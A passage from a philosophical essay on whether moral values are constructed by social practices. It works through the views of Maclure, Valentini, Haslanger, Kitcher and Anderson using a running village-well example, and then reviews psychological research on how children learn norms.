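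Maclure fills the gap with what he calls historical intersubjectivity, the practices through which people give values a lasting place in a particular society. In these practices, people form shared intentions, make commitments to one another and argue about what to do. Above all, in his view, they protest against what they see as unjust, as Indigenous peoples in Canada did against the residential schools that took their children away. He includes protest because he thinks discussion alone seldom moves people who benefit from the way things are.

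On this account, values exist in roughly the way that money, laws and football tournaments do. No individual can make a society give up the principle of equal dignity by ceasing to believe in it. But unlike a law of physics, the principle could change under forceful and widespread criticism. Realists such as Charles Larmore say that we live within an order of reasons that we did not create and have to answer to. Maclure thinks this is largely true of any one person. A child born in the village finds the queue already there and discovers what it requires of her. But the order as a whole depends on people's attitudes and practices, and changes slowly as they change.

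### A standpoint that belongs to everyone

This leads Maclure to disagree with Street about whose values count. Street thinks the standards that determine whether someone is mistaken ultimately come from that person's own judgements. Maclure thinks there is also a collective practical standpoint, made up of the norms and principles a society has developed. It needn't be harmonious, and he thinks it helps that actual societies contain conflicting values, because people can use some of them to criticise others.

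It also changes what he says about Caligula, the perfectly consistent torturer. Maclure agrees that such a person is conceivable but thinks he is highly improbable. People form their values within a moral context that shapes what they can see as a reason, so someone who grows up among others will almost always absorb some concern for them. Some further factor, such as a mental illness or a personality disorder, would be needed to explain a person like Caligula. Maclure concedes that his theory offers no grounds for criticising a society made up entirely of coherent Caligulas, but points out that no actual society is like that.

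Street could accept nearly all of this. She said only that if Caligula existed he would have a reason to torture, not that he was likely to exist. To disagree with her, Maclure needs his further claim that a society's rules give people reasons to comply whether or not they care about the rules. He says that breaking a rule doesn't alter its authority and that the offender usually has to face the consequences. The consequences might well give Caligula a reason to be careful, but that isn't the kind of authority Maclure has in mind. To establish that authority, he needs to explain how other people's acceptance of a rule can give a reason to someone who rejects it.

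### Does the practice itself matter?

The main objection to practice-based views is that a practice seems to give us a reason only if some further principle requires us to respect it. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (2024), a summary of her 2023 book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini agrees that we need such a principle, because many philosophers think that facts about what people accept don't by themselves imply anything about what we ought to do. She asks what that principle could be.

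Some obvious candidates for such a reason are that we shouldn't put others at risk, disappoint their legitimate expectations, or benefit from their cooperation without doing our share. On an ordinary morning, all three count against pushing in at the well. But none of them makes the norm itself important. A traffic law requires drivers to stop even when the road is empty and nobody is at risk. A norm of tipping applies even to a customer who never tips, when the waiter knows this and so has no expectations to disappoint.

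In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini suggests replacing the norm with a habit to see this more clearly. If the villagers drew water in order of arrival as regularly as they do now, but nobody thought they had to, pushing in would still cause collisions and spill water. If those are the only reasons to wait, the norm adds no reason that the habit wouldn't provide. Valentini calls this the deflationary view, on which norms matter morally only through their effects or because they require something we ought to do anyway.

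Valentini rejects the deflationary view because of cases like this one. You go camping and leave your barbecue outside your tent for the day. The family in the next tent use it for a feast, clean it and put everything back, and you never find out. They benefit and you are no worse off, but Valentini thinks they still did something mildly wrong. A society could have had an equally acceptable property norm that let people borrow things when it did no harm. So if the family acted wrongly, it must be because of the norm people actually have.

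Valentini's evidence is suggestive but not very strong. In another of her examples, her German father-in-law stops at a red light late at night, with no other car, person or camera in sight. She expects many Germans to approve and most southern Italians to laugh at him. If people's intuitions follow the norms they grew up with, those intuitions may only show how well they learned the norms. We may also find it hard to believe that nothing could have gone wrong in the barbecue case, because in real life people who borrow things without asking sometimes break them.

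### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini's own principle is that we ought to respect other people's commitments if they are authentic and morally permissible, and if respecting them isn't too burdensome for us. The obligation is "pro tanto", meaning other considerations can outweigh it. A commitment, in her sense, is a firm intention that gives direction to someone's life or conduct, such as bringing up a child well, practising a religion or keeping a house in a certain way. For example, if a host doesn't want shoes worn in her home, her guests should take theirs off, even if they are perfectly clean.

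The principle applies to norms because Valentini thinks they consist partly of people's commitments, so anyone who disregards a norm disregards those commitments. On her account, a norm exists when enough people publicly accept that everyone in a certain situation ought to do something. To accept this, they must believe it and firmly intend it to be a general standard of behaviour. Merely wanting this isn't enough, but the norm can exist even if people sometimes fail to follow it. In her example, villagers who normally queue for the bus hear one morning of a violent attack near their church and, in their distress, crowd on without noticing. They still have the norm, since they would apologise if anyone pointed this out.

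The queue at the well seems to meet Valentini's conditions. The villagers' support for it is authentic if they would still support it on reflection, even if nobody were punished for pushing in. Wanting people to take turns is permissible, and a traveller loses only a few minutes by waiting. Even if she comes from a village where people draw lots, and thinks that system is better, she still has some reason to queue here. Valentini says that when she moved from Italy to Britain, she felt bound to queue for the bus because the British wanted things done that way. The ban does not meet her conditions, because it is not permissible to be committed to keeping a family from water.

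Valentini's view also gives a sensible account of who can complain when someone breaks a norm. Margaret Gilbert holds that a social rule rests on a joint commitment, which gives every member of the population a right to every other member's conformity. Valentini objects that a queue-jumper would then wrong everyone who supports queuing, including people who were at home at the time. On her own view, the norm determines who is wronged, and a norm of queuing gives rights only to the people in the queue.

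One objection is that respecting a person's commitment means leaving them alone, not joining in, just as we respect Catholics without going to Mass. Valentini replies that most Catholic norms don't apply to outsiders, and that Catholics could not permissibly support a norm requiring everyone to practise their religion. The queue is meant for anyone who comes to the well, and the only way to avoid interfering with it is to wait. This is convincing about queues, but it depends heavily on what is permissible, and Valentini leaves readers to supply their own account of permissibility.

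In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, Nieswandt (2024) doubts that there is a duty to honour other people's convictions, and that Valentini's statement of its conditions is informative. She compares the difficulty of establishing such a duty to the one Kant faces in explaining why anyone has to value another person's humanity. The comparison is a good one, because a villager who asks why a stranger's commitments should matter to him is asking almost the same question that Korsgaard found so hard to answer.

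### One quiet morning at the well

Suppose the traveller reaches the well at dawn. A man is there before her, talking with a friend and in no hurry. She could fill her bucket and leave without delaying him, and nobody would notice. On the deflationary view, she has no reason to wait, or only the slight reason that she might have misjudged the situation. Valentini would say that she has a weak reason to wait, because the villagers are committed to taking turns. Someone who thinks that practices give reasons directly would say that she has a reason to wait just because it is the man's turn.

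Most people would probably ask him whether he minded. This fits Valentini's view quite well, because people don't usually ask permission unless they think someone else has a say. It also fits the direct view, on which the turn is his to give away. A deflationist can explain it as politeness, or as the easiest way to find out whether he is really in no hurry. A case like this seems unlikely to settle the dispute, and on ordinary mornings she should wait on all three views.

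The deflationary view also depends on practices more than it seems to. Pushing in would disappoint the man's legitimate expectation of going next, but that expectation is legitimate only because he arrived first and the practice at this well is to take turns in order of arrival. If the villagers drew lots, he might expect to go next without being entitled to. The general principle is that we shouldn't disappoint legitimate expectations, and the practice determines which expectations are legitimate. So even if practices give reasons only with the help of a principle, she still needs the practice to know whom to wait for.

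Defenders of the practice-based view might go further and ask why a principle is needed at all. If the fact that it is his turn can't be a reason without a principle that we should respect turns, then perhaps that principle needs another to support it, and so on without end. Like the realists who answered Korsgaard, they can say that explanation has to stop somewhere. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a principle behind every reason, but the objector can ask only why the queue gives people a reason and the ban does not, when the villagers accept and enforce both and "it's what we do here" is equally true of each.

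Valentini can answer her, because Valentini assumes that some moral principles are valid whether or not anyone accepts them, and uses these principles to decide which commitments are permissible. She takes no position on what makes the principles valid, so a realist could adopt her whole theory. Maclure could say that people also established respect for other people's commitments, over centuries of living and arguing together. But then this principle comes from social practice, just as the norm of queuing does, and he has to explain what authority it has in a village whose history never produced it.

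## If practices make values, how can a practice be wrong?

If nothing in the village's history has taught people to respect the banned family's interests, it is hard to say, on a practice-based view, what the villagers are getting wrong when they drive the family from the well. Critics therefore accuse such views of relativism. They also accuse such views of reification, because existing norms come to seem unquestionable.

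### Relativism and reification

The charge of relativism is easy to overstate, since a traveller from a place where everyone may drink can still condemn the ban. The practices she grew up with may even give her a reason to smuggle the family a bucket of water. But if the villagers' own practices contain nothing she can appeal to, she can't truthfully tell them that they are overlooking a reason to lift the ban. Most people who condemn slavery in ancient Athens think the slaveholders had a reason to stop, not only that a modern critic would have had a reason to interfere.

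Reification, or treating a practice people made as a fixed fact, is a problem even for people who never leave their own community. Rawls distinguished following a practice from deciding whether to change it, but the villagers have never let the banned family take part in changing one.

A practice can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. The ban on using the well leaves the family with little water to wash in, so they are often dirty, and the villagers say that such dirty people would foul the well. *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!* (Haslanger, 2007) quotes the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who uses the word "illusion" for an error that "builds a counterfeit reality of its own". The villagers are right that the family are dirty, but they mistake an effect of the ban for a reason to keep it.

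### A norm can last without being good

The ban's having lasted for generations is only weak evidence that it does the village good. In their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed that punishment can keep a practice going whether or not it benefits the group.

For example, suppose that a villager loses 1 unit of time or trouble by complying with a rule. If she breaks it, her neighbours have an even chance of catching her, and she loses 5 units if they punish her. She therefore loses 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units on average by breaking the rule, so she does better by complying. In general, she does better by complying whenever the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from punishment, is greater than the loss from complying. The rule's content doesn't affect this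 calculation, whether she has to wait her turn, turn the family away or wear a blue hat to the well.

If a villager expects the others to punish her for sharing her water, she expects to lose more by sharing than by refusing, even if she hates the rule and would like to share. Even if nearly everyone would prefer to end the ban, nobody may want to be the first to break it.

This assumes that somebody will do the punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish rule-breakers provide a public good, so others can benefit without punishing anyone themselves. The villagers could scold anyone who fails to scold, but somebody has to do that too. It helps that punishing takes little effort once almost everyone complies. Where people do keep it up, punishment and concern for reputation can sustain food taboos, clothing customs and harmful practices such as female genital cutting,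 according to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*.

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, found something similar in the laboratory. Players in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a common pot. In the harsher version of the game, every unit in the pot paid 0.2 units to each player, so the group got back only 0.8 of what it put in. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish one another and 3.4 when they could, and those who gave more than average did most of the punishing. After subtracting what they spent on punishment, players who could punish ended up 10.8 units poorer on average than those who could not.

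The researchers then showed the game to other people and paid them for correctly guessing how most participants would judge each contribution. More than half rated giving nothing as "very inappropriate", although it was the best thing for the group. Thirty of these people also saw a record of a real game with punishment, and those who saw more punishment tended to judge giving nothing more harshly. Perhaps the punishment persuaded them that giving nothing was wrong, but the games with more punishment may have differed in other ways. The players may also have brought the norm with them from ordinary life, where contributing usually does help, but they enforced it in a game where it made them poorer.

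A defender of old rules could appeal to competition between groups. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* treats this competition as the process that favours norms that benefit the group. Groups can compete without war, because people copy groups they admire or move to them. A village where people fight over water every morning may lose families to the village next door. This gives us some reason to expect that an old queue is useful, but much less reason to trust the ban, because a village can prosper while five of its 200 people go thirsty, and may even gain from having a common enemy.

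*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* describes another model, in which harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones. A norm in that model has to be burdensome to the individual, but it need not benefit the group. We can't use models like these to learn how many actual norms are harmful. But they do show that we can't infer that a norm is good just because people have enforced it for a long time.

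### Testing a practice against other judgements

If the age of the ban doesn't justify it, the villagers can still ask whether it fits their other beliefs. This is the method of reflective equilibrium, which treats no principle as a foundation that all other beliefs must fit.

Maclure's case for assisted dying starts from what we already accept about refusing treatment and sedating dying patients. He then asks whether assisted dying differs from these practices in a way that would justify prohibiting it. He thinks the right to life doesn't justify a prohibition, because we already let patients refuse treatment that would save them. He also considers the claims that dying people choose irrationally and that legalisation would start us down a slippery slope, and finds both weaker than the case for changing the law.

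Someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die could reach a different equilibrium. She could keep the prohibition, accept the right to refuse treatment and have doubts only about deep sedation. Maclure thinks some of our principles will always conflict, so the best we can do is find the answer that fits most of our firm judgements and conflicts least with the others.

Suppose the villagers let the banned family's donkey drink from the trough because they think it cruel to keep water from a thirsty animal. It is hard to see how they can think this and still keep water from the family. They could remove the conflict by letting the family drink, but they could also remove it by driving the donkey away. Which they do depends on which judgement they would find harder to give up, and the method doesn't determine which that should be.

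Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, has a more general worry. She accepts that the best we can aim for is an equilibrium among all our beliefs. Moral philosophers often aim for a narrower equilibrium between moral judgements, moral principles and undisputed facts. Haslanger thinks this narrower approach favours the status quo. In the village, nobody disputes that the family are dirty. A conscientious villager could count this as a fact, adjust everything else to fit and still believe in the ban.

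Critics can appeal to a society's own ideals, as Wollstonecraft and King did. This works best when people agree about what the ideals require. Defenders of American slavery and their white abolitionist opponents both accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of human beings before God, but disagreed about what these meant for a slaveholder. A deeper difficulty, which Stahl (2014) points to in *Criticizing Social Reality from Within*, is that racism and sexism pervade the concepts people use to understand themselves. If "villager" has always meant someone who may draw water, a principle that all villagers are equal does not help the family.

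### Not looking and not seeing

People may also prefer not to know that a practice is wrong. The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, whom Maclure quotes, attributes the persistence of slavery in the New World to a "morally culpable capacity to ignore willingly the suffering of human beings". She uses the term "affected ignorance" for choosing not to know something morally important that would be easy to find out. According to Wieland, she argues against the claims that growing up in a certain culture can make someone unable to know that an action is wrong, and that such a person is blameless.

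*Knowing Better* (Freedman 2024) describes a related kind of ignorance, which saves members of a dominant group from thinking about their privileges. A villager who enjoys the shorter queue might always walk home by the path that doesn't pass the family's house. His avoidance should encourage critics who work from within. If he avoids seeing the children carry water from the river, the sight would probably bother him, and it would bother him because of something he already cares about.

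But some people may be ignorant without having chosen to be. *Culture and Responsibility* makes this objection about Aristotle, who defended slavery. He may not have refused to look into the matter, because his aristocratic circumstances may have hidden good evidence of what enslaved people were capable of. The English slave trader John Newton is a harder case for both explanations. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes him as a deeply religious man who had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. Newton could hardly have avoided seeing that the people on his ships were suffering, but for years he didn't see their suffering as a reason to stop.

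Haslanger tries to explain how people come to see such reasons. In her view, social practices rely on shared meanings that guide what people notice and value, and we learn to follow these meanings smoothly, often before we are aware of doing so. When they mask an injustice or help to sustain one, she calls them an ideology. In 2019, the *Washington Post* reported that boys at a high school in Maryland had ranked their female classmates' looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. After forty girls protested, it held a meeting at which several of them described being harassed and abused. The boy responsible said afterwards that making the list had not seemed so terrible because such talk was normal around him.

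Haslanger is especially interested in consciousness raising, in which people who share a social position compare their experiences and come to see their situation differently. It might begin when a daughter of the banned family resents the walk to the river. Haslanger says this feeling is not yet a complaint against anyone, since a child who whines about bedtime gives his parents no reason to change it. So the daughter talks to her cousins, away from villagers who would correct them. She may have thought she had offended someone, or that one neighbour was unusually spiteful. If everyone has treated all her cousins the same way, she has evidence that the practice is at fault.

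Such groups sometimes need new words. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974, found that people had considered each of them ugly because she was smart. This had seemed a private misfortune, but once they called it "smart-ugly", they could discuss it as a pattern.

A change of outlook can feel like a revelation and still be a mistake. The other villagers might compare their bad luck and become convinced that the family have cursed the well. Haslanger therefore wants people to test their complaints against the experience of others and to correct for bias, especially bias that comes from having power. These checks would count against the curse theory, since the villagers have much more power than the family and have never asked the family about it. Haslanger assumes that there are some moral truths and leaves open what makes them true. Constructivists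 can use her method, but they still have to explain why its results are correct.

### Protest and the residential schools

Maclure's emphasis on protest draws on the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who argues that social conflicts often arise because people feel denied respect, and not only because they want a larger share of something. Lifting the ban would get the family water, but they might also want the villagers to admit that the family should never have had to ask.

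Maclure's main example is Canada's residential schools. The authorities forced Indigenous children to leave their communities for Catholic or Protestant schools, where they could not see their families during the school year or speak their own languages. Few Canadians now think this was acceptable. Maclure dates the change from the 1960s. Indigenous peoples resisted and made claims, and other Canadians slowly changed their minds. Maclure denies that Canadians had "spontaneously seen the moral light" or followed some abstract procedure.

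Moody-Adams also gives protest an important role. In *Making Space for Justice*, she calls progressive social movements "wellsprings of constructive moral inquiry" and suggests that philosophers could learn from them what justice demands.

Maclure goes further, arguing that if moral judgements change only when people struggle to change them, this suggests that moral reality is not independent of human attitudes. But people also had to struggle to get nineteenth-century doctors to wash their hands, even though infections never depended on what doctors thought. The history explains how Canadians came to think the schools were wrong, but it doesn't explain what made them wrong. A realist can accept all of Maclure's history and say that protest made people notice something that was already true. Maclure admits that he can't rule this out, and claims only that his own explanation is simpler.

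Maclure also has to say whether the schools were wrong in 1920, when most Canadians with any power approved of them. He says his view is not simple majoritarianism. He could point out that Indigenous parents lived under Canadian institutions too, so their values were part of the moral context. Many officials also believed that parents should bring up their own children, and could not have given a good reason for making an exception of these parents. On that basis, the policy was already a mistake by its supporters' own standards. This seems the right answer for Maclure, though it would be less convincing if the officials had cared less about families.

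### Progress or only change?

A realist can say that moral progress happens when people's moral beliefs or practices come closer to the truth. Maclure has no such definition, and says his theory still needs an account of progress. It wouldn't be enough to say that today's Canadians prefer their present values to their old ones, because people would prefer their new values after nearly any change. The villagers who introduced the ban after the feud, for example, presumably thought they had become wiser.

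Philip Kitcher offers a standard that doesn't depend on who is looking back. He holds that ethics has kept its original function of remedying failures of altruism. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on *The Ethical Project*, he thinks ethics progresses when it performs this function better, along with other functions that arise along the way. On his account, ethical truths are rules that people adopt in making progress and would keep through any amount of further progress. Kitcher therefore explains truth in terms of progress, while realists do the reverse.

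This lets Kitcher criticise a practice that everyone accepts. In *Afterthoughts*, a reply to his critics, Kitcher (2012) says that progress is "typically made blindly" and that socially enforced norms can "warp" people. He thinks early human groups made their rules on roughly equal terms, and that inequality grew over the last ten thousand years or so, as people domesticated animals and societies became larger. He regards this inequality as a distortion of what ethics was for.

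So it matters what ethics was for. Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, accuses Kitcher of shifting between two descriptions of its function, remedying failures of altruism and avoiding the social costs of those failures. The two descriptions can lead to opposite judgments of the ban. Keeping a family from water is plainly a failure of altruism. But if the ban stops two feuding families from meeting at the well every morning, it may also prevent fights, and the villagers could count it as progress on the second description.

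The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts that we know the original function. Perhaps people first guided one another's behaviour so that they could eat together without disgust, or to keep one another away from poisons and parasites. In *Afterthoughts*, Kitcher replies to similar complaints about his history by distinguishing the parts he has evidence for from those that only show how something could have happened. But even if the history were right, we could still ask whether it is good to fulfil this function, a question the reviewer also raises and Kitcher acknowledges. A villager who learned that rules began as a remedy for selfishness might ask why he should use them that way now. Most of us would answer that other people's needs matter, and we believed that before we heard anything about early human groups.

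The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) argues in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* that if people changed their norms through learning or discovery, we have reason to think the change is progress, without assuming in advance that the new norms are better. Her two main examples of such processes are reducing bias and what she calls experiments in living, in which people try out a norm and see what it is like to live by it.

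Anderson (2014) applies this to the abolition of slavery in *The Quest for Free Labor*, which describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour after slavery ended. By disputing the terms, formerly enslaved people helped to shape what others understood by freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs about themselves. Anderson concludes that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' abstract moral arguments would have given them. This is good evidence that people who try out a norm can learn things they would not have learned by thinking about it, especially when those affected by the norm help to interpret the results.

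The villagers could try lifting the ban for one summer. Those who expected the family to foul the water or start fights would find out whether they were right. But a villager who thinks the family don't deserve to drink has made no prediction, so nothing that happens that summer can prove him wrong. He might still change his mind after standing next to them in the queue every day. Anderson would probably say that he had lost a bias, while the villager's brother might say that pity had given him one. To decide between them, we need a view on whether pity helps people see what matters, and it's hard to defend one without relying on values the brother rejects. So Anderson avoids begging the question in disputes about facts, but perhaps not in disputes like this one.

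Realists are not much better off. They can say what progress is, but like constructivists, they have to look at who was consulted, what people learned and which predictions failed to find out whether it has happened. They have no separate way to compare the old and new norms with the moral truth.

### A society without dissenters

The only society Maclure admits he could not criticise from within is one made up entirely of consistent Caligulas, which does not exist. But people who aren't torturers can still agree on something cruel. Maclure mentions the ancient Greeks, who thought it natural to enslave foreigners they had defeated. These Greeks also loved their children and kept promises to their friends. We can imagine a city where every citizen agrees that such slavery is natural and none of their other beliefs count against it.

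If the enslaved people live in the city, the agreement is probably not complete. Haslanger quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who thinks "a gut refusal to be subordinated" lies somewhere in every human being. Even a woman who has learned to think she deserves to be a slave minds being thirsty. A critic could start from her thirst, but the city's practices did not create it. Maclure can accept this much, since he says morality depends partly on ordinary facts, such as the fact that human beings can suffer. But he still needs something that makes her suffering a reason for the citizens, because their practices don't make it one.

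Maclure has even fewer grounds for criticizing a practice whose victims live somewhere else. Suppose the citizens never enslave anyone, but sail out each spring to rob villages whose people they never trade with or talk to. The two sides share no practice, and nobody in the city minds the raids. On Maclure's view, outsiders may have excellent reasons to fight the raiders, but the raiders seem to have no reason to stay at home. A realist can say that they do, but must then explain how anyone could know it, given where our values came from. Most people will feel more certain that the raiders have a reason to stop than that any theory of what reasons are is correct. If they are right about the raiders, at least one reason does not come from any practice that the raiders share.

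## How do people pick up norms and values from those around them?

Each generation in the village has to learn its practices from the one before, whatever makes those practices right or wrong. Most children will know who waits at the well, and who never drinks from it, long before they can explain either rule. Psychologists once studied this learning mainly by interviewing children. More recently they have watched what small children do when a puppet gets something wrong, and the results suggest children can pick up a rule very early and from very little evidence.

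### Constructivism about children

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg were constructivists about how children develop, not about moral truth. They thought that children build their own understanding of rules by dealing with other people and thinking about the problems that come up, rather than simply absorbing what adults tell them. This is a claim about how moral understanding forms, so a moral realist could accept all of it and add that children gradually discover moral truths.

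In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget asked children about the rules of marbles. The younger ones tended to treat the rules as fixed by an authority, while older ones thought the players could agree to change them. Kohlberg asked older children and adolescents about dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug he can't afford to save his wife. He was more interested in their reasons than in their verdicts, and sorted the reasons into three levels, which *Promoting a Safe Environment in Our Cities* summarizes. At the pre-conventional level, people obey to avoid punishment, and later to get something in return. At the conventional level, they want others' approval, and later to maintain law and order. Most adults never reach the post-conventional level, where people judge the laws themselves by more general principles. If Kohlberg was right, most of the villagers would defend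 the ban by saying that decent people follow it.

Interviews may underestimate young children, because a child can understand a rule without being able to discuss it. Piaget's followers asked, for example, whether cows could have been called horses. Young children often get such questions wrong, but answering them requires imagining a different history, which is hard in itself. Paulus and Schmidt write in *The early development of the normative mind* that the older view was that young children follow norms out of fear of punishment and deference to adults, with little grasp of where a norm applies. Later experiments that relied less on talking suggested otherwise.

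### The puppet who played it wrong

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught children a game they had invented, called "daxing". In one version, a player threw a block that was half red and half blue, and could put another block through a hole in a wall only if the blue side came up. After the child had played for a while, a puppet arrived and started building with the blocks. Sometimes the puppet had first said that it was going to dax too, and sometimes that it would rather build.

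The 24 three-year-olds in this experiment protested much more often when Max had said he was daxing, even though he did exactly the same thing each time. Some told him, "It does not go like this!" In a simpler version, 24 two-year-olds also objected more when Max had said he was joining the game, but they gave him orders and didn't talk about how the game should go.

The children rarely minded building when Max wasn't playing, so they can't have objected merely because they disliked it. They seem to have understood something like Searle's formula, that an action counts as a certain move only in a certain context.

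In these experiments an adult had taught the children how to play. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested whether children would infer a rule without any teaching, in two experiments with 48 three-year-olds each. In the second, a woman took pieces of junk out of a rubbish bag, looked surprised, laughed and did something pointless with them, such as dragging a piece of bark towards her with a hooked branch. Some children saw her do this for their benefit. Others saw a stranger at the next table do it on purpose, or do it by accident and say "Oops!" A puppet then moved the bark in a slightly different way.

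Each child had four chances to object. On average, children objected 0.94 times when the woman had shown them the action, 0.81 times when the stranger had acted on purpose and 0.19 times when she had acted by accident. In the first experiment, where the objects came from the woman's own bag and some looked like real tools, the corresponding averages were 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38. Schmidt and colleagues call this "promiscuous normativity" because the children inferred a norm where none existed.

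The name makes the effect sound larger than it was. In the junk experiment, even children who had seen the action done for their benefit let the puppet carry on about three times out of four. The researchers acknowledge that the rates were low and suggest that some children were too shy to speak up. Still, the comparison with accidents suggests that children look for rules in what people do on purpose, not in everything that happens.

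The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that the children had a norm in mind. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, she suggests that a child may just find it unpleasant when the puppet does something unexpected. By that age, some children have learned that words like "No!" and "must" can get other people to change what they are doing. This could also explain the daxing experiment, even though Max built with the blocks in both conditions. A child who has just heard him say that he will dax expects him to dax, so building may surprise her more than in the other condition. Heyes proposes making the right and wrong actions equally familiar to help separate the two explanations.

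There is also some evidence from infants too young to talk. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, since pupils widen with surprise. The infants showed surprise when a group rejected someone who had behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who had behaved differently. If this is right, infants may expect a group to disapprove of people who act differently before they understand what the group is doing.

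### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy actions that are obviously useless, a tendency psychologists call over-imitation. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried hard to prevent it. They trained 63 children aged three to five to point out "silly" steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for getting it right. An experimenter then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent container, adding a step that visibly did nothing. He told the child to get the turtle out however they liked, and left the room.

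Many children repeated the useless step. Few of another 62 children, who saw no demonstration, did so, which shows that the containers were not too difficult for them. The odds of performing the useless step were 5 to 147 times higher among children who had watched the adult, depending on the container. The researchers then told the children that the study was over and asked them to check quickly whether the turtles were back inside. The children kept copying, though less often with one of the three containers. Another 29 children copied about as often as the first group, even though the experimenter had warned them not to do anything "silly and extra".

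Lyons and colleagues conclude that when children watch an adult handle an unfamiliar object on purpose, they automatically come to believe that each step helps make it work. This is usually a good way to learn about a complicated device. On this account, the children were mistaken about how the container worked, not trying to please anyone.

Later studies fit better with the idea that children see the useless step as part of how one does the thing. When Ben Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds about such a step in 2011, most did not say it was necessary, although most said so about a similar step that was. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children protested when a puppet left out the useless step, especially when the adult had emphasized the method. If they had merely thought the step was needed to get the result, they should have lost interest in it once they saw someone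 get the result without it. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children copied a useless step at least once, and those who copied it rated it, if anything, as sillier than the other children did.

It matters for the village which explanation is right, because a summer without the ban could correct a child who thinks the family would foul the water, but not one who thinks keeping the family away is just what people do at a well.

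Whether children copy an action depends on its costs and on what they think they are supposed to be doing. Keupp and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers copied useless steps less often when doing so had a material cost. But Zhao (2023) found that when an adult had presented the task as having a certain goal, children kept to that goal despite significant costs. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* warns that researchers have used such different tasks and scoring methods that it is hard to say which effects are stable.

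The character of the person children copy can matter less than one would hope. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports on 89 preschoolers who at first copied a person who had behaved badly towards others as readily as one who had been helpful. They preferred the helpful person's method only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. A village child who has never seen a well without a ban is in the same position as the preschoolers who knew only one way.

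### Do children treat all rules alike?

Since the 1970s, the American psychologist Elliot Turiel has argued that children don't absorb every rule in the same way. He and his colleagues told children about, for example, someone who hits another child and someone who breaks a rule about what to wear to school. They asked the children how bad each action was, whether it would be wrong in another place and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it.

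According to *Questioning origins*, children as young as three or four treat rules against harm, unfairness and violating people's rights as holding everywhere, whatever an authority says. They treat rules about matters like etiquette as local and created by authorities or conventions. Their behavior seems to match these judgments. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites experiments in which three-year-olds objected when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule but not when it tried to opt out of a conventional one. They also enforced moral rules on everyone, but conventional rules only on members of their own group.

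So a village child who sees that thirst hurts the banned family may think it wrong to make them go thirsty, even if every adult she knows approves. But Turiel usually asks about harms that children know from the playground, and no adult at the school defends hitting as a way of keeping order.

In earlier studies, people usually judged harmful acts to be serious, wrong everywhere and wrong whatever the authorities say. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, suspected that the choice of examples had produced this result. They asked people online about a much wider range of harmful actions, including some by adults, and did not find the usual pattern. In one case, a ship's officer inflicts a harsh physical punishment on a sailor. People condemned this on a modern ship but were more lenient if it happened centuries ago, when such punishments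 were customary.

*Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* objects that people might think the punishment was just as wrong then, but blame the officer less because everyone around him thought it was right. This is reasonable, since we often make the same allowance for our grandparents. It would be more convincing if participants had judged the act and the officer separately. Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, points out that two of the study's examples were playground ones and didn't produce the usual pattern either, so the difference between children's and adults' misdeeds can't be the whole explanation.

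Most of this research took place in rich countries, but *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* compared adults in five small-scale societies, including Tsimane' and Shuar communities in South America and a Fijian fishing community, with adults in a Ukrainian village and two Californian cities. The researchers described serious wrongs, such as a man beating his wife without provocation or cheating a stranger at a market, and varied whether the act had happened long ago or far away, or an important person had said it was acceptable. People generally condemned the act less severely in those cases. This suggests that even a rule against harming people can depend, for those who hold it, on where the harm happens and who approves.

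The distinction between moral and social norms may be a matter of degree. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* asked people about many kinds of norm and found that they tended to think others follow norms about harm the most for the norms' own sake and the least for reputation. But the kinds of norm didn't divide neatly into moral and social. Turiel seems to be right that children don't treat all rules alike, and that harm makes a difference very early. There is much weaker evidence that children reliably recognize harm as wrong when the people around them have a ready justification for it, as the villagers do.

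### Working out how far a rule extends

A child who hears a scolding has to work out what it was for. The American philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children can do this with the kind of statistical reasoning people use to learn words. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues offer this as an alternative to two explanations of the fine distinctions people make between right and wrong. One is that emotions produce them, and the other is that people are born with a moral grammar, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks they are born with a grammar for language.

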